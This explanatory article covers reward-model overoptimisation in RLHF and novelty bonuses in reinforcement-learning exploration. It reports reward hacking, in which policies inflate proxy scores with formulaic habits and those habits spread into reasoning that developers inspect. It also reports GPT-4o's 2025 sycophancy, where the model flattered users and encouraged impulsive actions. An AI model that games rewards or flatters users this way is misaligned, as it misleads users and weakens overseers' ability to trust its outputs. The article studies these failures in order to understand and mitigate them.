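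The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curves to the data, separately for each method, and $b$ has nothing to do with the KL price $\beta$. Roughly, $a$ says how much the policy gains from moving at all, and $b$ how quickly the gain wears off. Setting the slope to zero gives the location and height of the peak:

| Method | Distance $d$ at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
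|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | $a/(2b)$ | $a^2/(4b)$ | $a/b$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{a/b-1}$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

Best-of-N loses its whole gain at twice the distance at which the gain peaks, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times its own peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence there.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different curve shapes, not by deriving them. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to N = 60,000.

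Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold score began to fall. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while $b$ fell smoothly. Even a small fall in $b$ matters, because $b$ appears in the exponent. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. Lowering $b$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a KL divergence of 20.

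More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger policy didn't exploit the flaws in a reward model sooner than a smaller one, though one might expect it to. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. They compared only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

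With the widely used KL penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would have. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and they left the penalty out of all their other runs.

They also calculated how much the gold score could gain from refitting the reward model on fresh comparisons during training. If $k$ successive reward models each cover an equal part of the distance, the final gold score rises by $b\,d\log k$. At the distance where the gold score would peak with a single reward model, four rounds would give 2.4 times that score. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. Even if it holds, refitting doesn't recover what the policy loses to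 random errors in the scores (the optimiser's curse), because that loss is already part of $a$.

These gold and proxy reward models all used the GPT-3 architecture, so they may make some of the same mistakes. A proxy's scores would then match the gold model's more closely than they match human preferences, and overoptimisation against real human preferences could start earlier than it does in the curves.

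### What newer models confirm and change

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, which labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gain over the initial policy grew roughly in proportion to

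$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may use. Whichever of the two runs out first limits the gain.

The data impose a limit because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and, in the simplified model that Aouad and colleagues use, contain no information about any others. If the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $2M$ is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ better than a typical one, which is 4.2 standard deviations for 3,000 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by only about a quarter. Both figures assume that every response could answer every prompt. In practice few can, which lowers the limit. The KL divergence worth allowing also grows only with the logarithm of the data, by about 4.6 for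 each hundredfold increase.

The formula fitted the measurements with an R² of 97% to 99%, and it also held when the researchers added noise to the labels. They optimised by best-of-N and by reweighting responses directly according to their scores, so the study is good evidence about how data limits selection but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps producing new kinds of response.

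Newer evidence on the KL penalty comes from actual reinforcement learning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters against a reward model fitted to 3,000 comparisons. After 600 steps, the average response contained about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers, and 39% of responses closed with a summary. By then, the proxy reward was about 0.7 standard deviations above the average score from two stronger reward models.

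The researchers then changed the reward and varied the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$. At first, the policy responded equally fast regardless of $\beta$. The response later levelled off at about half of what the exponential multiplier in the exact optimum implies. In one experiment, the policy behaved as if training contained a second, hidden KL penalty with a $\beta$ of 0.003 to 0.007, similar to the explicit 0.005 in the standard runs.

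Gao and colleagues had described something similar. PPO limits how far the policy moves in a single update, and this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they didn't know why. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer can't judge the safety of a run from $\beta$ alone, because $\beta$ has little effect early in training and is only one of the constraints on the policy later.

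### Counselling and creative writing (2026)

The next example uses a different measure, because gold models are themselves reward models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (October 2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, on two tasks without checkable answers. In one, the model wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. In the other, it wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on human preferences between stories.

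They measured quality with outside benchmarks. For counselling, one language model played the patient through ten turns and also judged the conversation on a scale from 1 to 6. For stories, a language model gave marks that add up to a score out of 100. Each run lasted 200 steps:

| Task and reward | Best score during training | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
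| Counselling, with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the proxy reward kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which the policy gets a high proxy reward in ways that don't increase the true reward.

In this case the policy raised its reward mostly through habits of style. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. Neither habit is harmful in a single response. A counsellor might reasonably say "Okay", and a reward model that compares one reply with another cannot detect how often the policy says it.

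The habits also appeared in the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, although the reward model scored only the answer. When the model was writing stories, the share of its reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues suggest that rewarded patterns can carry over because the model writes its answer as a continuation of its reasoning. Another likely cause is that the training algorithm reinforces the reasoning along with the answer when the answer scores well. This carryover matters because developers read such reasoning to check what a model is doing.

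Dynalize, the remedy they tested, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores and looks for bad habits in those that scored above their group's average. It can add one new penalty at a time, written as a short description of the habit. A judge model then checks every new rollout and takes off half a point for each penalty that applies. A penalty lapses once no rollout in a step shows the habit.

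The counselling run produced 20 penalties for habits such as asking several questions at once, offering the patient a list of options, or explaining the science behind an exercise unasked. In one published example, a patient says that praying is all they can do about their stress. The policy trained without penalties opens with "Okay", sums up the patient's worries and asks whether they want to talk about something else or keep going. The policy trained with penalties asks what the patient prays for when they think of their sick grandfather. At the end of training, more than 90% of replies from the policy trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average was over four per reply. With penalties, the average was below two.

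Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new comparisons from the rollouts, each marking a high-scoring response with none of the listed habits as better than a response with at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. A policy trained against the new reward model went through the same rise and fall, and most of the habits it picked up differed from the earlier ones.

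The nearly identical accuracies did not predict this. Even a list of known exploits with thousands of examples protected mainly against those exploits. However, the researchers retrained only once, and several rounds might work better.

Longer conversations didn't solve the problem either. In another run, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model could detect that the policy was repeating itself. The benchmark score still rose and then declined.

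The size of the benefit is uncertain. No people judged the results, and the model that proposed the penalties also served as the judge in the benchmarks, although two other judge models rated the same counselling conversations and put the penalised policy ahead by similar or larger margins. About half of the advantage in counselling comes from one of the benchmark's five criteria, whether replies sound natural and free of formulas. The penalised policy led by 1.14 points on that criterion and by 0.19 to 0.35 on the other four. Because the penalties target formulaic replies, they would be expected to help most on that criterion, and the evidence that they improve the counselling itself is weaker.

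Penalties also start late by design, so "Okay" spread as quickly in the penalised run as in the unpenalised one until a penalty for it took effect. Each run covered a single task, and checking every rollout with a judge takes extra computation.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the increase to a reward.

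ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses. This alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible, since the personality's instructions asked for playful language and would have produced some goblins anyway.

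An audit of the training provides better evidence. OpenAI compared rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the rollouts with those words. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher, but even a small preference can add up in training if it is consistent.

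The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The same parameters produce every personality's responses, so a habit learned under one set of instructions can show up under another.

OpenAI describes a second route, through the data for later training. Developers often reuse a model's rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns by imitation. If some of the rewarded rollouts contain goblins, the next model learns to write about goblins before its own reinforcement learning begins. The habit then no longer depends on the reward that created it, and it is already common enough that any later reward with a similar bias would have many examples to reinforce.

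A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so these changes came too late for it. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model in writing not to bring up goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

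OpenAI directly measured the reward's preference for creature words. It also observed their spread beyond the Nerdy personality, but it inferred the cause, and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. Some other reward, or data that all the personalities shared, could have raised the rates both with and without the Nerdy personality. The loop through fine-tuning data is plausible, and that data does contain examples with creature words, but OpenAI doesn't say how many and reports no comparison with a model trained without them. Goblin mentions fell when the Nerdy personality disappeared, but that would have happened with or without transfer, because two thirds of them came from that personality.

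OpenAI also doesn't explain how it built the Nerdy reward. It may have been a model fitted to human choices or a language model that graded responses for nerdiness. The mechanism is the same in either case, but without knowing which it was, we can't count the goblins as a failure of human feedback.

### The flattery of GPT-4o (2025)

The GPT-4o case of April 2025 involved human feedback. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

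The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses and so probably strengthened the effect.

This can happen without any change in the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response one point below a candid one, and users' ratings score it two points above. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering response scores 0.4 points lower overall ($-0.8 + 0.4$). At 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher ($-0.6 + 0.8$), and training starts to reinforce flattery. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights.

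In OpenAI's tests before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations that could delay a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released the update.

Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so the trial relied partly on the same information as the new reward. If users approve of flattery in the moment, rewarding their approval trains the model to flatter, and a trial that measures approval will not reveal the problem. The robot hand's evaluators made a similar mistake, but they could see it once the white lines were there, whereas a person who receives a pleasant answer may never find out what was wrong with it.

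OpenAI has since said that it will hold back a release over problems of this kind even if trials with users go well. It calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". It has also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly. The explanation doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed, or whether they alone would have caused the problem.

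### What experiments and company reports can establish

To find out whether one reward caused a habit, researchers would have to train the same model twice and change only that reward. OpenAI reports no such comparison for either case. In the goblin case, it removed the personality, the reward and the creature words in the data, so even if the goblins disappeared, researchers couldn't tell which of these changes mattered. Only OpenAI can examine the rewards and the data.

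Wang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on their much smaller model. They made eight versions of a reward model that rewarded headers, lists, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less than the original did. They trained all eight on the same pairs of responses and changed only the labels. A ninth version, the placebo, went through the same procedure with labels that preserved the original preferences. The researchers then started nine runs from each of six trained policies, one with each reward model, for a total of 54. Each run lasted 200 steps and used the same prompts in the same order. If a policy then used more headers than the placebo-trained policy with the same starting point, the change in the reward was the cause.

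Before the runs, they predicted the results from the covariance between each feature and the change in reward among responses to the same prompt. For example, if the responses with the most headers gained the most reward from an edit, they predicted that the policy would write more headers. For six of the eight edits, this method gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which the predictions were consistent, and it explained 82% of the variation in headers, lists and length. A simpler forecast, based only on how much the reward model rewarded each feature, explained 50%. It did worse mainly because it missed changes in length, which can occur because a reward for formatting can also favour the longer responses that contain it.

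The other two edits raised the value of summaries and lowered that of headers. Under them, the policies' responses grew until 48% and 30% hit the length limit, so the researchers excluded both edits from the main analysis under a rule set in advance. The same covariance also predicted, almost perfectly, which edits would most widen or narrow the gap between proxy and gold scores over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 that ranking had reversed. A developer who tested repairs in short runs could therefore have chosen one of the worst. When the researchers used better reward models instead of deliberately altered ones, the early ranking held.

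One controlled experiment found no clear effect. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, then tested whether its confidence still matched its accuracy on 1,000 exam questions. The average mismatch rose from 9.7 to 10.3 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). This isn't the collapse the title describes, but it doesn't show that such a reward is harmless either. The training was short, and in a check beforehand the model had corrected the planted answer in two cases out of three, so the reward may have been too weak to overcome what the model had already learned.

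As Gao and colleagues point out, experiments with a gold model also can't measure the mismatch between the labels and what people really want, because the gold model's scores are the truth by definition. They measure only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels. If the gold model scored flattery highly, GPT-4o's flattery would count as an improvement. To study that kind of failure, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the approval used in training, such as whether the hand was actually holding the object.

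## How do novelty bonuses work, and when do they mislead an agent?

Search can go wrong by finding responses whose rewards are too high, but it can also stop too early. An agent only knows the rewards of options it has tried. Suppose option A gives a point 60% of the time and option B 70% of the time. The agent tries each once, and A gives a point while B doesn't, which happens 18% of the time. If the agent then always picks the option with the higher average, it picks A forever, because A's average stays above zero while B's stays at zero.

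The simplest way to explore, ε-greedy, is to act at random now and then. This works when a single lucky action can find the reward, but not when finding it takes a long series of correct actions. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even when an expert plays. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

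Engineers therefore add a second reward for reaching something new:

$$r_t = e_t + c\,i_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the task's reward at step $t$, $i_t$ is the exploration bonus, and $c$ is its weight. The methods differ mainly in how they measure novelty.

### The upper-confidence rule

If there are only a few options and the agent can try each repeatedly, it can score them by

$$\bar r + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

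and pick the highest score. $\bar r$ is the option's average reward so far, $n$ the number of times the agent has tried it, and $t$ the number of the round. Take round 100, with rewards between 0 and 1:

| Option | Tries | Average reward | Added term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| B | 10 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.46 |

The agent tries B, even though B's average is lower. If B's average stayed at 0.5, the agent would choose it 44 times in a row before A's score was higher again. The added term for an option the agent isn't choosing also grows slowly with $t$, so the agent always returns to it eventually.

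The score is a plausible upper limit on the option's worth. For a given number of tries, the chance that the true average lies above it is at most $1/t^4$, or one in 100 million at round 100. Choosing options by this limit is called optimism. If the agent is right about the option, it gains reward; otherwise, the new tries lower the estimate.

### Counting visits

In a game, the agent also has to travel to whatever is new. Older count-based methods do this by putting the bonus into the value of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from that situation onwards:

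$$V(x) = \max_a\left[\hat R(x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')] + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right]$$

$\hat R(x,a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $x$, $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken $a$ in $x$, and $x'$ is the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of each state includes the value of the next, so a bonus in one state also raises the value of the states that lead to it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 at a door ten steps away adds about 0.90 to the value of heading there.

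Exact counts are useless if states almost never repeat. Two screens of a video game usually differ in some pixel, so nearly every count is zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. Their agent trains a density model, which gives each possible screen a probability based on the screens so far. The agent records the probability $\rho$ of the current screen, trains the model on that screen once, and records the new probability $\rho'$. A model that simply counted would give $\hat N/\hat n$ before and $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$ after, where $\hat n$ is the total number of screens. Solving these two equations gives the pseudo-count

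$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If the probability rises from 0.010 to 0.019, the pseudo-count is about 1. If it rises only from 0.010 to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is 99, because one more example hardly changes the model. Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.048 in the first case above and 0.005 in the second.

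The pseudo-count depends on the density model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) lists requirements for the model, including that it must never give a screen a lower probability after seeing it and that it must learn more slowly over time. Even with a suitable model, the pseudo-count is only roughly proportional to the real count. In the game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side started near zero and grew with the number of crossings, but it was only a fraction of the real count.

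A novelty bonus was enough for Bellemare and colleagues' agent to learn a route through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames. One run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames, whereas most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

### Curiosity as prediction error

Another measure of novelty is the agent's error in predicting what happens next. A network called a forward model predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The error should be smaller for states the agent has visited more often.

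Errors in raw pixels are a poor guide, since leaves moving in the wind are hard to predict and usually irrelevant. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) therefore measures the error in learned features. A second network, the inverse model, receives the features of two successive states and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this task favours features that the agent's actions change. If $\phi(s_{t+1})$ stands for the features of the next state and $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ for the forward model's prediction of them, the bonus is

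$$i_t = \big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

The inverse model isn't trained to encode anything that the agent's actions don't affect. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that the agent will get no bonus for reaching inherently unpredictable states.

That conclusion fails if the agent's own action triggers the randomness. In a well-known thought experiment, the noisy-TV problem, an agent that earns a bonus for surprise gets stuck in front of a television showing static. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by adding a television to a maze, along with an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning with features from either an inverse model or a random network, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently in long runs.

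The same study offers a reason why curiosity often works well in games even when the agent isn't given the score. Game designers tend to make progress lead to new scenes, so an agent that seeks new scenes makes progress. Success in games is therefore weaker evidence that curiosity will work on tasks that aren't designed this way.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues avoided predicting the future at all. Their method, random network distillation (RND), starts with a target network whose parameters are random and never change. A second network, the predictor, trains on the screens that the agent sees and learns to reproduce the target's output for each. The bonus is the remaining error:

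$$i_t = \big\|\hat f(s_t) - f(s_t)\big\|^2$$

where $f$ is the target and $\hat f$ the predictor. The target's output means nothing, but it is always the same for the same screen, so there is no randomness in the answer. The predictor can also be large enough to match the target in principle. A large error should then mean that the predictor has trained on few similar screens. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers trained a predictor on zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new examples of that other digit fell as their number in the training data rose.

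The agent's expected bonus included novelty from later games, so dying in a risky attempt didn't end its chance to earn more. Its expected score counted only the current game, because otherwise the agent could have collected an easy early reward, died on purpose and started again.

Burda and colleagues compared RND with the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a bonus, and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen's features. These are the average final scores on six games with rare rewards:

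| Game | RND | No bonus | Next-screen prediction error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

As far as the researchers knew, RND was the first method to score above the human average on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Even without the game's score as a reward, RND agents regularly found more than half of the rooms, and one found 21. But on three of the six games, the bonus made little or no difference.

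In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen ran into the noisy-TV problem. The game randomly repeated the agent's previous action, a common precaution against agents that memorise a fixed sequence of moves. At the border between two rooms, the agent therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across. It moved back and forth there, earning rewards for prediction errors that practice couldn't remove.

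Once an RND agent had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these interactions stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to survive, so their bonus stays high.

The bonus also didn't produce long-term plans. The level has four keys and six doors, each door uses up a key, and two doors block the final room. The agent therefore has to leave some easy doors shut to save two keys for the end. The bonus it earned for saving keys was too small to make up for the points it lost by leaving those doors shut, and the agent only rarely stumbled on the solution.

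### Do the gains carry over to other games?

Researchers had tested novelty bonuses with different learning algorithms and amounts of training, which makes the published scores hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tested pseudo-counts, inverse-model curiosity and RND with the same agent, Rainbow, and the same 200 million frames per game. They tuned each method on Montezuma's Revenge and then ran it on other games with the same settings.

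On Montezuma's Revenge, ε-greedy did poorly and the bonuses helped. The oldest bonus, the 2016 pseudo-count, matched the newer ones and reached about 5,000 points. But on five of the six games with rare rewards, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and ε-greedy clearly beat them on Gravitar. Researchers had called these games hard to explore after testing weaker agents on them, so Ali Taïga and colleagues suspect that better learning algorithms produced much of the later progress.

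On easier games, pseudo-counts lowered the score in every case but one, while RND and inverse-model curiosity roughly matched ε-greedy. An agent maximises the bonus along with the game score even when it doesn't need the bonus, and this can draw it away from scoring points.

This is good evidence against judging a bonus by Montezuma's Revenge alone, but it is a less fair test of RND. The benchmark used RND's bonus without the separate treatment of score and novelty, which had contributed to the original result. Burda and colleagues had also trained for nearly 2 billion frames in most of their experiments, about ten times as many as the benchmark. Even with the longer training, though, their own table shows little or no advantage for RND on Gravitar and Solaris.

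### When RND itself falls for the noise

RND gives the predictor a fixed target for each screen, but the screens themselves can still be random. Each burst of static is a new image that the predictor has never trained on. The predictor could learn the right output for any single image, but new ones keep appearing. RND can therefore give static a high bonus, as it would a place that the agent has hardly explored.

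Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, tested novelty bonuses in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. They added an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. Random network distillation (RND) and inverse-model curiosity did well without this action, but agents using either method got stuck on it when it was available. The researchers think RND remains vulnerable whenever such a trap contains many new states.

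Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, found the same in a 3D maze where the agent had to reach a red box but could watch white noise at any time. RND's bonus was highest for the noise, and the agent did worse than one with no bonus. Their remedy rewards the novelty of a surprise instead of its size. A memory network learns to reconstruct the agent's past prediction errors, and the agent gets a bonus only for errors that the network reconstructs badly. Adding this to RND raised its average return by about 25%, to 0.9, compared with 0.85 for the agent without a bonus. The bonus for noise shrank, but it was still higher than the bonus for the walls or the box.

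Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead subtract the noise that the agent expects. Their forward model predicts both the next state and how far off that prediction will typically be, and the bonus is roughly

$$i_t = (\text{prediction error})^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the predicted size of the noise and $\eta$ a weight. For static, the two terms can cancel. In small grid worlds, a noisy television had almost no effect on this agent, while it greatly reduced the number of places that an ordinary curious agent visited. The subtraction is only as good as the estimate of the noise, which can be unreliable in unfamiliar places, just where the agent needs it.

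The game Bank Heist also contained a trap that the experimenters had not added. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, and the banks reappear at random positions whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. An agent trained only on inverse-model curiosity kept leaving and returning, dropping dynamite on the way. Its score rose because new banks sometimes appeared right on top of the car, but it covered less and less of the maze. With the noise subtracted, the agent explored more of the maze but scored lower, so the score was a poor measure of exploration here.

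### Rewarding progress instead of error

An older answer to the noisy television is to reward the agent for getting better at predicting. If $e_n$ is its error on something after $n$ observations, learning progress is

$$e_n - e_{n+1}$$

Suppose an agent's prediction error for a new room falls from 0.8 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over four visits, while its error for static stays at 1. An agent rewarded for error always prefers the static, but one rewarded for progress, measured as the drop in error between visits, gets 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from the room and nothing from the static. According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding progress in 1991, soon after his first version of curiosity had run into the noise problem.

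Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. For a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first, the first flip gives on average 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the next flip gives about 0.007 bits, although it is as hard to predict as the first. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, an information-gain bonus fades to zero as the agent learns the rules of its environment. A prediction-error bonus has no such guarantee in a noisy environment.

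The drawback is that the agent has to work out how each observation changes its beliefs, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. Caron and colleagues describe a substitute that takes less computation, which trains several forward models and uses their disagreement as the bonus. If all the models predict the same random static, the bonus is zero. This may not work as well in practice. Le and colleagues included a disagreement bonus in their maze, and it too failed to beat the agent without a bonus.

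Information gain can also fade too quickly. Bellemare and colleagues show that it is never larger than $1/\hat N$ for the density models they consider. Kolter and Ng had already proved that no bonus that shrinks as fast as $1/N$ can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour in every environment. After 100 visits, $1/N$ is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for $1/\sqrt N$. An agent may therefore give up on an option after a few unlucky early tries, which is the problem the bonus was supposed to solve.

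### How a lasting bonus changes the best policy

A novelty bonus that never fades can change which policy is best, as well as slow learning. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can either end a run by taking an exit worth 1 point or watch static for a bonus of 0.2 per step. Watching forever is worth $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$ points, more than the exit. The best policy under the combined reward is therefore never to leave, and better training makes the agent stay more reliably.

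The agent loses 0.1 points for each step it delays its exit, so it gains from another look as long as the bonus is above 0.1. With a count bonus of $0.2/\sqrt n$ for the $n$-th look, it gains from the first three looks and then has no reason to stay. In later runs it can go straight to the exit. Engineers can get a similar effect by reducing the weight $c$ during training.

Some extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged even if they last. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this holds for any extra reward of the form

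$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The potential $\Phi$ is a number that the designer gives each state, for example a higher one for states nearer the goal. Adding such guidance is called reward shaping. Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

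because every term but the first cancels. (If the run ends, the final state needs a potential of zero.) The sum depends only on where the agent started, so it changes the total for every policy by the same amount and can't alter which is best.

If the state of watching the television has a potential of 2 and the state before it has a potential of 0, walking up to the television earns $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Every further step in front of it earns $0.9 \times 2 - 2 = -0.2$. With discounting, these losses add up to exactly −1.8, so the agent gains nothing overall by staying.

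Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that the condition is necessary, in the sense that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. Ordinary novelty bonuses don't have this form, since the agent earns them on reaching a new state and doesn't lose them on leaving. Shaping can't replace these bonuses, because the designer needs to know in advance which states deserve a high potential, and they are meant for cases where nobody knows this.

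### The alarm that the agent never checks

All the traps so far involve an imperfect measure of novelty or an agent that is still learning. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask what an agent would do if it maximised its bonus perfectly.

Their example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent switches the machine on, it makes a permanent choice between two modes:

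- *Inspection* tells the agent at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays off.
- *Play* keeps the display on. It shows digits and colours in response to the buttons, partly at random, by a rule that the agent already knows.

The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. An agent that inspects loses no information by not playing, since it could simulate the display by flipping a coin and applying the known rule, but an agent that plays can never recover what it would have learned by inspecting. The alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent.

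Several well-known bonuses nevertheless favour play:

- **Counts.** After inspection, almost every observation is a zero, so the agent earns less and less. Over 100 steps, it collects a bonus of roughly 20 with Viteri and colleagues' version of the pseudo-count. With the display on, it can collect about 30. They prove that for any scoring period of at least 64 steps, every optimal policy skips inspection.
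- **Surprise.** The display's colour is as unpredictable as a coin flip, so it is worth one bit of surprise each time, forever. Every optimal policy skips inspection, whatever the discount factor.
- **Empowerment**, a bonus for having influence over future observations. The agent can change the digit on a working display but not on one that is off, so it keeps the display on.

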